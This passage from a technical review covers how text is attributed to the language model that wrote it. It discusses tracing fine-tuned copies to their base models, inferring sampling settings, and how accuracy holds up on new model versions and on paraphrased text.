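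The best classifier chose among 108 bots, where random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Averaged across bots, it correctly identified 43.6% of a bot's comments (recall), and when it named a bot, it was right 46.0% of the time (precision). The correct bot was among its ten best guesses for 69.7% of comments. With only ten bots to choose from, recall rose to 61.7%.

Diwan and colleagues made the classifier's answers much more reliable by letting it give no answer when the probabilities of its first and second choices were too close. Precision rose to 87%, but recall fell to 27%, which means the classifier answered for only about 31% of the comments. This could suit someone searching a large collection for likely matches, but someone who needs to identify the source of a particular comment would get no answer about 69% of the time.

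Much of this success probably came from recognising topics. Text from the bot trained on r/wallstreetbets, a forum about risky investments, formed the most distinct cluster, while text from the bots trained on r/science and r/askscience lay close together. A comment by a human investor might well have landed in the r/wallstreetbets cluster too.

Word probabilities worked badly on the same comments, with a precision of at most 7.8%. Diwan and colleagues suggest that pretraining influences these probabilities more than fine-tuning does, so all 108 bots look similar. They scored each comment with the original BERT and GPT-2, averaged the probabilities, and counted how many words fell into each of ten ranges of rank. The averaging offers another explanation, because comments from very different sources can have the same average, as with the single perplexity discussed earlier.

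A likelihood comparison across all 108 fine-tuned copies might do better, because the copy trained on investment talk would assign a term like "puts" a much higher probability than the others would. The study did not include this comparison, because in its setting an investigator has only text from each bot. Its result is good evidence against using average word probabilities from an unrelated scorer, but it does not show how well confidence-based methods would do with suitable candidate models.

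### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its base

An investigator may want to know which base model a fine-tuned copy came from, more than which copy wrote a text. For example, a company might want to know whether a competitor built a chatbot on the company's open model in violation of its licence. Identifying the base model is a different problem from identifying the copy, because the base model did not write the text and fine-tuning may have hidden the patterns typical of its output.

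Identifying a fine-tuned model's base model is in one respect easier than identifying the exact copy, since there are usually far fewer base models than fine-tuned copies. Munir and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on pretrained models was 93% accurate when the GPT-2 texts came from a fine-tuned copy, compared with 96% when they came from the original. Accuracy on the fine-tuned copy may have dropped further than this, because the test also included texts from three unchanged models. If accuracy on those stayed at 96%, accuracy on the fine-tuned copy must have been about 84%.

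*Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, held in August and September 2022, that tested this task under harder conditions. Contestants could send prompts to 12 anonymous fine-tuned models and had full access to 11 possible base models. One of the 12 was not derived from any of these base models, and two shared a base. The interface sampled at a temperature of 3, which makes unlikely words far more common than usual.

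Thirteen teams took part, and the winner traced seven of the 12 models. The top three teams worked by hand. They asked about the current president or COVID-19 to date the training data, tried prompts in Chinese and Indian languages, and looked for models that produced computer code or repeated themselves. Two contestants used a clue from the service rather than the text: they noticed that certain models took longer to load and guessed that these came from the largest base models.

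Manual work won narrowly. The organisers' automatic method traced six models by comparing how often each character began a model's replies, but it generated 500,000 replies, while the winner sent 1,212 queries. The clues were also unreliable. No team traced a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on COVID-19 research, perhaps because its knowledge of the pandemic made its base look newer than it was. Only one team recognised the model whose base was missing from the list. Merkhofer and colleagues warn that manual methods will not scale to many possible bases, particularly if those bases share training data.

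Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Pairs*, automated the task for ten base models and one fine-tuned copy of each. Their best method worked as follows:

1. It collected each base model's replies to 10,000 varied prompts and trained one classifier per base to recognise that base's replies.
2. It trained the classifiers further on a small set of prompts chosen to bring out peculiarities in each base's training data.
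3. It gave the fine-tuned model's replies to all ten classifiers and picked the base whose classifier accepted the most.

This traced eight of the ten copies. The method that had won the contest and a simple search for identical replies each traced five. Perplexity traced only one, no better than guessing would on average.

Perplexity failed even though the method compared candidates. It computed the perplexity of the fine-tuned model's reply under each base model and treated a low value as evidence for that base. Foley and colleagues call the result a loose approximation of how similar two models are, and point out that repetitive replies have low perplexity and lead to wrong attributions. Many models can easily predict a reply that keeps repeating one phrase, so its low perplexity is weak evidence of which base the fine-tuned model came from.

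Differences in quality among the base models probably made attribution less accurate. The candidates included GPT-2 XL and the much smaller DistilGPT2. Suppose a fine-tuned DistilGPT2 writes a text that averages 4.5 bits per token under its own base and 3.9 under GPT-2 XL, because the larger model predicts English better. Comparing these raw scores would wrongly select GPT-2 XL. If ordinary English averages 5.0 bits under DistilGPT2 and 4.1 under GPT-2 XL, the text is 0.5 bits below average for DistilGPT2 and only 0.2 below for GPT-2 XL, so comparing the differences would correctly select DistilGPT2. Sniffer, the method described earlier that uses perplexities as features, rescales its scores for a similar reason. Foley and colleagues describe using raw perplexities, so their result shows the weakness of that rule more than any lack of information in the probabilities.

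The theoretical guarantee for likelihood comparison does not apply here either, because it assumes that one of the candidates wrote the text, and in this task none of them did.

The score of eight out of ten is unstable. When the researchers trained classifiers on general prompts alone, the number of correct matches varied between one and six as they changed the number of prompts, with no clear trend. With only ten copies and one run of each method, small differences between methods mean little.

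Foley and colleagues fine-tuned two of the base models on several datasets, varying the amount of data and the number of passes through it. The new data's similarity to the original training data affected tracing more than the length of fine-tuning did. A multilingual model became very hard to trace after fine-tuning on Tajik, a language missing from its original data. Training on another model's outputs can also hide the base model. Ko and colleagues trained two different open models on text from GPT, and their method attributed both to GPT.

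Newer tools look for more direct evidence of descent. According to *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), ProFLingo sends a suspected copy specially designed queries, while REEF compares the internal activations of two models on the same inputs. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, go back to the starting weights. They found that even an untrained model strongly prefers certain tokens, that these preferences depend on the random seed, and that faint traces of them survive training. Their method, SeedPrint, compares two models in four steps:

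1. Feed both models the same random inputs and record the output of the final internal layer.
2. List the dimensions with the highest average values in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each remaining dimension, measure how closely the two models' values rise and fall together across the inputs.
4. Test whether these correlations are higher than two unrelated sets of random numbers would produce.

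SeedPrint linked each of four small models to its own starting weights and found no link in four mismatched pairs, even though all the models had learned from the same data in the same order. It also linked five public models to their base, Llama 2 7B, including Code Llama, which had trained on another 500 billion tokens. REEF also recognised these five, but it failed a harder test with small models. After further training on code, a true descendant scored 0.557 for similarity to its base, lower than the 0.580 scored by an unrelated model.

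The text of models trained on the same data becomes harder to distinguish as training continues, but their internal activations evidently retain a link to the starting weights. Detecting that link requires access to the internals of both models, so it can help settle a dispute about copied weights but cannot identify which model generated an anonymous text. Four mismatched pairs are also too few to measure SeedPrint's false-positive rate.

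### Close relatives among current models

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* provides the best recent evidence on text from related models. The study collected one answer from each model to each of 799 mostly open-ended prompts, using the same decoding settings throughout. It then trained a linear classifier on the combined features described earlier. All answers to a given prompt were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier was never tested on a prompt it had seen in training.

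With one model from each of eight families, accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Pairs within a family gave very different results. Guessing is right half the time in each of these:

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its 0731 version | 66.7% |
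| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% |
| Mistral Small and Mistral Small 3.2 | 94.4% |

The exact order is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives figures for the Llama pairs that differ by up to three points. It is clearer that, among the Llama models, a change of generation was usually easier to detect than a change of size within one generation. This would make sense if models released together share more training data, though the study could not check what data the developers used.

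The classifier separated the two Mistral models almost perfectly, even though they belong to the same family and both have 24 billion parameters. Their developer must have changed something that strongly affects the answers, and later fine-tuning is a likely explanation. An investigator therefore can't assume that two versions of a model are hard to distinguish, and needs reference outputs from both.

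In the most controlled test, the researchers trained LoRA updates for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 maths problems, using two different datasets separately. They then added only a fraction α of each update to the original weights *W*₀:

*W*(α) = *W*₀ + α Δ*W*

Here Δ*W* is the full update, and α took the values 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. These values give a series of models that move away from the base in small steps along a single line. The prompts were general rather than mathematical, so a classifier could not succeed just by recognising the subject of the fine-tuning data.

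For Llama, separation from the base grew steadily as the strength α increased. Averaged over all strengths, including the very weak ones, accuracy against the base was 58% to 60%, depending on the type of feature. Neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable, at 51% to 53%. Qwen changed more, with accuracy of 68% to 70% against the base and 55% to 57% between neighbouring strengths.

Part of this gap follows from the design. A full-strength model is a whole update away from its base but at most a fifth of an update from its neighbour. If the average features shift in proportion to α, the neighbours differ by at most a fifth as much. Random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of texts, so detecting the smaller shift equally well takes about 25 times as many texts. A comparison of large sets of outputs might therefore separate the neighbours even though accuracy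 on single answers is near chance.

Real fine-tuning runs may also be easier to distinguish than these neighbours. Scaling one update changes its strength but not its direction, whereas two separate runs can move the weights in different directions even on the same data. The experiment shows how finely a classifier can measure the strength of one update, but it did not include a second run on the same maths problems.

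## What changes when only the decoding strategy differs?

When an investigator knows which modern chat model wrote a text, the text gives only faint clues about the decoding settings. But when the model is unknown and the reference outputs come from different settings than the text in question, even good attribution methods can lose 10 to 20 points of accuracy, and methods that rely on a single probability score can drop to about chance.

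### How temperature shifts the scores

Model A from the earlier three-token example gives the tokens x, y and z probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so A now writes x two-thirds of the time and y and z one-sixth each. Under A's original probabilities, this text averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 = 1.33 bits per token, compared with 1.5 for text generated at a temperature of 1. A perplexity threshold chosen at a temperature of 1 is therefore wrong for text generated at 0.5.

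A likelihood comparison is more robust. The table gives each text's score under the ordinary probabilities of both models, which an investigator who doesn't know the temperature would use.

| Source and temperature | Bits per token under A | Bits per token under B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5 | 1.333 | 1.441 | A by 0.107 |
| A at 1 | 1.500 | 1.661 | A by 0.161 |
| A at 2 | 1.586 | 1.774 | A by 0.189 |
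| B at 0.5 | 1.405 | 1.178 | B by 0.227 |
| B at 1 | 1.500 | 1.361 | B by 0.139 |
| B at 2 | 1.573 | 1.566 | B by 0.007 |

The lower temperature shrinks the margin for A's text from 0.161 to 0.107 bits because more of the text is now x, which is equally probable under both models and so doesn't help tell them apart. The investigator therefore needs about one and a half times as much text for the same reliability. B's text is harder to attribute at high temperatures, which make the three tokens more equally common and therefore more typical of A. Above a temperature of about 2.1, the comparison attributes B's text to A.

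The margin for A's text shrinks only because the investigator is using the wrong probabilities. If they knew the temperature was 0.5 and applied it to both candidates, the text would favour A by 0.378 bits per token, more than twice the margin at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature cuts B's probability for z from 10% to 2.4%, so each z in the text becomes much stronger evidence against B.

The entropy test checks whether a text's log-perplexity matches the model's own entropy. It doesn't compare the model with a second candidate, so a shift caused by decoding isn't offset. At a temperature of 0.5, the log-perplexity of A's text is 0.167 bits below the expected 1.5, so a two-sided test with a tolerance under 0.167 bits would wrongly decide that A did not write it. Radvand and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 when they measured the test's AUC, which avoids this problem.

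Decoding changes also affect distance-based methods. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 moves A's average token frequencies by 0.20, almost the distance between A and B (0.21). The text is still closest to A's centroid, but an open-set rule with a maximum distance could easily reject it.

### What one token can rule out

Top-k and top-p sampling make some tokens impossible at each position. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the remaining tokens the truncation set. If an investigator knows the model, the prompt and the preceding text, a single token outside this set is enough to rule out the k or p value being tested.

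In the earlier example, a model continues "The weather was" with "cold" (50%), "warm" (30%), "fine" (15%) or "odd" (5%). If the next word is "fine", the model did not use top-k with *k* = 2. If it is "odd", the model did not use top-p with *p* = 0.9, at least at a temperature of 1.

Temperature can change which words top-p excludes, but not which words top-k excludes, because it changes the words' probabilities but not their order. At a temperature of 0.5, "cold" and "warm" together have a probability of 93%, so if the model applies temperature before top-p, top-p with *p* = 0.9 also excludes "fine". An investigator therefore has to test top-p and temperature together.

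The absence of excluded tokens is weaker evidence, but it gets stronger as the text gets longer. If a cut-off would remove 5% of the probability at each position, pure sampling produces no excluded tokens in a run of 100 only 0.6% of the time. If the cut-off would remove 1%, this happens 37% of the time.

This kind of proof is unreliable without the prompt, because a word that the prompt made likely, such as "penguin" in the earlier example, can seem to lie far outside the truncation set. Using a guessed cut-off in a likelihood comparison is also risky, since one wrongly excluded token gives the whole text zero probability under its true source. Giving every token a small minimum probability prevents this.

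### Recognising the settings from the text alone

The first systematic test used Grover, a news generator from the GPT-2 era. Tay and colleagues generated roughly 90,000 articles under each decoding setting and trained classifiers to recognise the setting from up to 500 tokens of text. The table compares a linear classifier that ignores word order with the best classifier that takes word order into account.

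| What differs | Guessing | Without word order | With word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 33.3% | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| Top-p: 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 33.3% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| Top-p: five values from 0.95 to 0.75 | 20.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% |
| Top-k: 10, 20, 30 | 33.3% | 54.5% | 55.5% |
| Top-k: 10, 30, 50 | 33.3% | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Model size: three versions of Grover | 33.3% | 43.7% | 43.7% |

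Settings were easier to tell apart when the gap between them was larger, and nearly all of the signal came from word choice. This makes sense because a tighter cut-off removes rare words wherever they would have appeared. Surprisingly, accuracy was higher with five top-p values than with three at the same spacing, even though a random guess is less likely to be right with five. This may be because the two lowest values are the easiest to recognise.

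Newer evidence suggests that changes of decoding setting are harder to detect than changes of model size, although earlier results showed the opposite. Sun and colleagues applied their classifier to the outputs of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its accuracy on pairs of decoding strategies ranged from 50.0%, which is chance, to 59.6%. It identified the correct temperature out of five between 0 and 1 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The same approach was much further above chance at distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5.

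A likely reason is that chat training concentrates probability on a few tokens, so changing the temperature has less effect. Sun and colleagues probably also used less training text than Tay and colleagues. Either way, Tay and colleagues' conclusion that small changes in decoding settings leave recognisable traces does not carry over well to this newer model.

The easiest pair to tell apart was ordinary sampling and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but accuracy was only 59.6%. An investigator with access to the model could do far better. With the weights and the prompt, they could check whether every token was the model's most likely one, and a long text from ordinary sampling would almost certainly fail that check.

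### Estimating the settings with access to the model

An investigator who has the model's probabilities can estimate the temperature directly. In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) looks for the temperature that makes the observed tokens most likely. At that temperature, the model's expected average score equals the average score of the tokens in the text. For a text that averages 1.33 bits per token under A, the estimated temperature is 0.5.

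This answer is right only if A wrote the text. B's text at a temperature of about 0.32 also averages 1.33 bits under A, so the method would again return 0.5. Mikhaylovskiy found similar problems with real models, using 200-token texts at temperatures from almost 0 to 2.4. Most models estimated the temperature of their own texts well, except at the low and high ends. At very low temperatures the output stops changing, so the exact value can't be estimated from the text.

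When one model estimated the sampling temperature of another's text, accuracy depended on the pair. Models in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families gave reasonable estimates for one another. DeepSeek's distilled models often overestimated the temperature, and some pairs involving Gemma or Phi showed almost no relation between the estimated and true values. Subject matter also shifts the estimate. Under a Qwen3 model, the estimates averaged 1.10 for human-written jokes and 0.92 for Python code, although no model had generated either.

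Someone who can query a service doesn't need its probabilities. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, send the same prompt many times and count the different first words that come back. The prompts have many roughly equally likely answers, such as a request for random adverbs. The method works as follows:

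1. Query the service with two prompts that have very different numbers of possible answers.
2. If both prompts settle on the same number of different words, take that number as *k*.
3. If the numbers keep disagreeing, conclude that the service uses top-p.
4. To estimate *p*, take a known model's probabilities for the possible answers and add up as many of the largest as there were different words.

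Suppose one prompt has 504 equally likely one-word answers and another has 13. Top-k with *k* = 10 samples from ten words for each prompt. Top-p with *p* = 0.9 samples from 454 words for the first and 12 for the second.

Ippolito and colleagues tested this on four open models with values of *k* between 1 and 500. The estimate was within 5 of the true value for 71% to 81% of the systems. They also report average errors of 0.9 to 2.3, but these can't all be averages of the error size. For GPT-2 XL, the reported average is 0.9, but a fifth of the estimates were off by at least 6, which alone would bring the average size to at least 1.2. Perhaps errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

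They also asked an early version of ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, and it returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. Four such prompts gave estimates of *p* between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. OpenAI had not published the setting, so no one could check the estimate, and a model that assigns very low probability to certain numbers would produce the same pattern.

An auditor may only need to know whether a service has changed its decoding settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared outputs at various settings with outputs at a temperature of 0.5, using Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B. Its rank-based test detected the differences more reliably than MMD, the distance between sets of outputs described earlier. This is the closest to a direct comparison of a distance with another kind of score when only decoding differs, but the auditor needs many outputs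 and a trusted copy of the model.

### How far settings move detection scores

Most recent work on sampling settings concerns detection, which means deciding whether a model or a human wrote a text. This work shows how much scores can change when the model stays the same, but not how often an investigator would name the wrong model.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, had Llama 3.2 3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 settings. Average perplexity was 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5 and 38.1 at 1.0, while the human texts averaged 14.3. The averages are somewhat unstable, presumably because of a few extreme texts. Average perplexity fell from 16.0 to 9.6 when *k* rose from 50 to 75, although a larger *k* allows less likely tokens. Still, a rule that labels low-perplexity text as AI-written could not work at both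 temperatures.

Binoculars, a detector that compares a text's log-perplexity with the cross-entropy between two models, had an AUC of 99.3% at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.0% at 1.1. At 1.1, its scores still separate human and AI texts almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction, because the AI text has become more surprising than human writing. A second threshold for unusually high scores would fix this. A second threshold would not help Fast-DetectGPT, another detector, with text generated under a mild repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely. Its AUC on that text was 44.4%, and the scores of human and AI texts were thoroughly mixed.

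Dubois and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words themselves. When they trained it on texts from temperatures below 1, it was right on only 63% of texts from temperatures above 1. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on every group of settings. This is good evidence for collecting reference outputs at several settings, although the experiment involved only one generator.

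Temperatures up to 1 seem to cause little trouble for methods that use many features of a text. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) trained a distance-based detector at three temperatures and tested it at three others, all between 0.01 and 1.0, with almost no loss of performance. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a classifier using 14 features of style lost a modest amount of accuracy as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Lexical diversity was the most useful feature throughout, but Dubois and colleagues found that it depends heavily on temperature. On average, the share of different words fell below 72% after 28 tokens at a temperature of 0.5 and after 121 tokens at 1.0.

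*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) found that as sampling broadens, average log-likelihood deteriorates faster than scores based on how token probabilities fluctuate along the text. Above a temperature of 1.2, even the fluctuation scores can reverse. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that several established detectors also became noticeably worse on text from GPT-5, a newer model, when a frequency penalty discouraged repeated words.

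### When the settings change between training and test

The most useful test of attribution between models comes from La Cava and Tagarelli's *OpenTuringBench* (2025). They had seven open models write news articles from the same headlines at a temperature of 0.01, and trained methods to recognise the seven models and human writers. They then tested the methods, without retraining them, on new articles generated at 0.7 and 1.0. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect method.

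| Method | 0.01 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under GPT-2 Medium | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.078 |
| OTBDetector | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.838 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.886 |

La Cava and Tagarelli's method, OTBDetector, combines contrastive training with a nearest-centroid rule. They describe it as the best method at 1.0, but the contrastive encoder DeTeCtive scores higher in their own results.

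The log-likelihood method computes one average per text under GPT-2 Medium, which is not one of the candidates, so it already performed poorly at 0.01. A higher temperature shifts that average for every source, much as it shifted A's perplexity in the three-token example. The gap between the first row and the others is therefore not evidence that distances work better than likelihoods.

Ko and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they ran ATLAS, their clipped likelihood comparison, on the same benchmark. When the temperature changed, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 89.7% for ATLAS and from 99.8% to 84.4% for OTBDetector. It fell from 89.9% to 70.2% for their version of Sun and colleagues' classifier, and from 61.7% to 27.3% for Sniffer, which uses perplexities from several outside models as features. OTBDetector's 84.4% almost equals La Cava and Tagarelli's result for it at temperature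 1.0 alone, so the test probably used mainly texts generated at higher temperatures.

ATLAS may hold up better because its scores depend only on how the candidates compare at each token. If a higher temperature makes a token equally surprising under every candidate, the scores don't change. If the surprise differs between candidates, clipping limits the effect on the scores. Ko and colleagues didn't test clipping separately for temperature, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

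Using outside scoring models does not always make a method sensitive to temperature. The accuracy of StatEnsemble, another method that uses statistics from such models, fell only from 61.9% to 60.5% when the temperature changed, though it was much less accurate than ATLAS at every stage.

All of these methods had learned only from text generated at a temperature of 0.01, which is close to greedy decoding. Using reference outputs from several temperatures might recover much of the lost accuracy, as it did for Dubois and colleagues' detector. The diffusion study by Li and colleagues can't settle this, because it used the same decoding strategy for both models in each pair.

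No published study appears to compare distance-based methods with a likelihood comparison on current models that differ only in decoding. Such a study would generate texts from one model at two decoding settings, then score each text by its distance to reference outputs and by its exact probability under each setting. Given the weights, the prompt and the right settings, the likelihood comparison should do at least as well on average as the distance-based methods. It is unknown how much of any advantage would remain for an investigator who has only the finished text.

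## How accurate is attribution on new topics, new model versions and rewritten text?

The best current methods lose little accuracy on new topics, considerably more on new model versions, and often most of their accuracy when another model has rewritten the text. Scores above 99% come from tests in which the training and test texts share topics, prompts and model versions. Real investigations rarely meet these conditions, because developers keep releasing new versions and people edit what models write.

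### New topics and new versions

MAABench, a benchmark published by Ko and colleagues in October 2026, tests attribution on new topics and new model versions, separately and together. It contains texts from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Each method is trained only on the oldest version in each family, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and is then tested on recognising the family from texts by three later versions, up to GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. The training data include about 30,000 news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews per family. Patent abstracts and forum questions appear only in the tests.

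All models received the same prompts and had to write 90 to 220 words of prose without headings or lists, so the methods could not rely on formatting. The table shows accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 20.

| Method | Familiar conditions | New topics | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 45.6 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 32.6 |
| StatEnsemble | 74.4 | 58.1 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
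| Sniffer | 76.0 | 64.5 | 52.0 | 47.6 |
| OTBDetector | 99.5 | 94.9 | 70.2 | 63.5 |
| DeTeCtive | 99.5 | 94.7 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| Linear classifier on a tuned encoder | 99.6 | 95.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| ATLAS | 99.7 | 98.0 | 84.3 | 74.3 |

Binoculars, StatEnsemble and Sniffer compute statistics from the token probabilities of fixed outside models. OTBDetector, DeTeCtive and the linear classifier modeled on the design of Sun, Yin and colleagues fine-tune an encoder so that its vectors separate the families. ATLAS, the clipped likelihood comparison described earlier, adapts one open model to each family. The tests on new topics also used a different instruction, asking the model to write as a patent specialist or a forum member, so the results reflect both the new topic and the new instruction.

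The three encoder methods start from the same seven-billion-parameter model but choose a family by the nearest centroid, a vote among the ten nearest training texts, or a linear classifier. On new versions, their accuracies are within two points of one another, which is less than the 2.5 points by which OTBDetector's accuracy varied between training runs. Whether a method uses a distance or a classifier therefore makes little difference here. Replacing the encoder vectors with family-specific likelihoods raises accuracy by more than 12 points.

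However, ATLAS's errors are skewed towards Claude. On new versions, it attributed 32.5% of Gemini's texts and 13.7% of GPT's to Claude. When the topic was also new, these shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. With all five families equally common, at most 57% of the texts it attributed to Claude in that test could have come from Claude, even though it recognised more than 92% of Claude's texts. An attribution to Claude is therefore much weaker evidence than the overall accuracy of 74.3% suggests.

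Accuracy also fell as model versions got further from the one in the training data. On the newest GPT version, ATLAS and OTBDetector were within 1.5 points of each other, so ATLAS may lose its advantage as new versions of a model are released.

### Why family-specific likelihoods do better

StatEnsemble and ATLAS both use token probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B, so access does not explain the gap between them. StatEnsemble reduces a text to eight averages, most of which measure how predictable the text is to an outside model. Text from two families can be equally predictable for different reasons, like the sources in the three-token example. The averages also shift with the subject and the model version, which moves texts across the classifier's learned boundaries. ATLAS compares the families token by token, so a shift that affects all of them equally cancels out, as with temperature.

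The encoder methods have a different weakness. Their training rewards any feature that separates the families, even one that a later version will lose. If Opus 4.6 often uses a particular phrase, a classifier can rely heavily on it and fail when Opus 5 stops using it. ATLAS is trained to model everything a family writes, so its evidence should be spread over more features. Ko and colleagues designed it for this reason, and the results are consistent with it, but they did not check which features the other methods had relied on.

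Clipping, which limits how much a single token can count, explains only part of the improvement. With 10,000 training texts per family, ATLAS led the best encoder method by 14 points on new versions, and about a third of that lead came from clipping. When the topic also changed, the lead was about eight points, and more than half of it came from clipping. These shares are approximate because the results come from single training runs.

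The likelihood approach also needs far less data. With 1,000 texts per family, ATLAS reached 80.1% on new model versions, more than any encoder method achieved with 30,000.

ATLAS has its largest lead on OpenTuringBench, the benchmark behind the temperature tests in the previous section. After training on news articles alone, it identified the source of 95.7% of essays. DA-MTL, another classifier built on a tuned encoder, was next at 62.2%, and OTBDetector reached 47.9%, slightly less than StatEnsemble. On a new kind of text, the encoder methods lost only about five points on MAABench but at least 37 here. This may be because MAABench has four types of text, whereas training only on news doesn't teach a classifier to ignore features peculiar to news.

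Even ATLAS does poorly on mixed authorship. It correctly attributed 41.9% of the OpenTuringBench texts in which a model had revised and continued human writing, and no other method exceeded 32.4%.

### Constrained tasks and other languages

According to *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, the kind of task can affect accuracy more than the topic does. The paper's eight-family classifier averaged 75.5% accuracy when trained on three sets of prompts and tested on a fourth, compared with 81.4% when all four sets contributed to training. Random guessing would give 12.5%. One of the four sets covered five tasks, with 40 prompts for each.

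| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arguing a case or giving advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explaining a concept | 84.7% |
| Combining supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

Models have less room to differ when someone supplies the content. Recognition also varied widely between models. Among the texts that combined notes, the classifier recognised all 40 by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 by Llama 4 Maverick, but at most 16 by any other model. The study reports only these recognition rates, so the classifier may also have wrongly attributed many texts by other models to those two.

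Knowing the prompt would make attribution more accurate. Removing what all eight answers to a prompt had in common raised accuracy with embeddings alone from 30.3% to 48.8% on rewritten passages and from 26.3% to 53.1% on combined notes. An investigator could do something similar by sending the prompt to every candidate model, but few anonymous texts come with their prompt.

Changing the language reduces accuracy more than changing the topic. A classifier trained on English answers identified the source of 34.8% of Persian answers and 39.0% of Chinese ones. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language reached 86.4% for Persian and 83.6% for Chinese. However, they also used word and character frequencies, which the researchers left out of the cross-language test because they depend on the language and its script.

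### Rewritten and shortened text

The same study removed clues from the texts step by step and also used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase the texts. The table gives accuracy in percent across the eight models.

| Version of the text | All features | Word and character frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| Without the opening and closing words | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Also without formatting | 71.9 | 72.5 |
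| Also without punctuation and capitals | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| Full paraphrase | 71.9 | 68.2 |
| Full paraphrase without punctuation, capitals and the rest | 55.9 | 53.9 |

Even the last row is far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so models leave traces in more than their layout and favourite openings. But the researchers apparently trained a new classifier for each version of the text. If so, the figures measure how much evidence remains in the altered text, and a classifier trained on the originals could not use all of it.

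Shorter excerpts contain less of this evidence. When long answers had been paraphrased and stripped of surface clues, the classifier was about 50% accurate on whole answers, 27% on 50 words from the end, and about 22% on 50 words from the beginning or middle. These results do not establish a minimum length for attribution in general. Several methods exceeded 99% accuracy under familiar conditions on MAABench's texts, which average fewer than 200 words. Those methods had about 30,000 training texts per family, whereas this classifier had about 640 per model.

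*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) tested the harder case, in which a classifier trained only on original texts has to identify the source of rewritten ones. Seven models wrote passages about financial risk, and another model rewrote them. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

| Version of the text | Linear classifier on word frequencies | Fine-tuned transformer |
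|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated and translated back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to hide the source | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in another style | 29.0% | 9.4% |

The transformer's 9.4% accuracy is below chance, so the change of style pushed texts towards particular wrong sources. A confident answer about such a text could be worse than no answer.

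Rewriting barely affected detection. A separate classifier distinguished the rewritten passages from human ones with an AUC above 99.99%. The comparison was easier than it might seem, because the human texts were extracts from company filings and the generated texts were summaries. Still, the result shows that a rewritten text can remain recognisable as machine-written after an attribution method can no longer identify its source.

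The rewritten passages still contained evidence of their source, but the original classifier had relied on features that rewriting changes. When Armstrong added examples of the same kinds of rewriting to the training data, the accuracy of a classifier on character sequences rose from 51.0% to 99.8% on paraphrases and from 49.0% to 99.3% on restyled passages. When Armstrong left out one kind of rewriting at a time, accuracy on the omitted kind was 83.4% for restyled passages and at least 99.7% for each of the others.

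These recoveries are probably optimistic. All the rewriting used one broad set-up, and the paper does not say whether rewrites of the same passage could appear in both the training and test data. If they did, the classifier could have recognised a passage by its content.

In another study, training on paraphrased texts restored only part of the lost accuracy. *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attribution method, RidgeFT, on scientific texts by five models. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 26.4% after a paraphrasing model rewrote the texts, and rose to 60.4% when the encoder's training data included some paraphrases. The test covered 500 texts, so chance cannot explain changes of this size.

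When one model rewrites another's text, the result has, in a sense, two sources, and much of the final wording comes from the rewriting model. None of these tests included that model among the candidates, so they don't show whether a method would name it. In some investigations, it could be the more useful answer.

### When no candidate wrote the text

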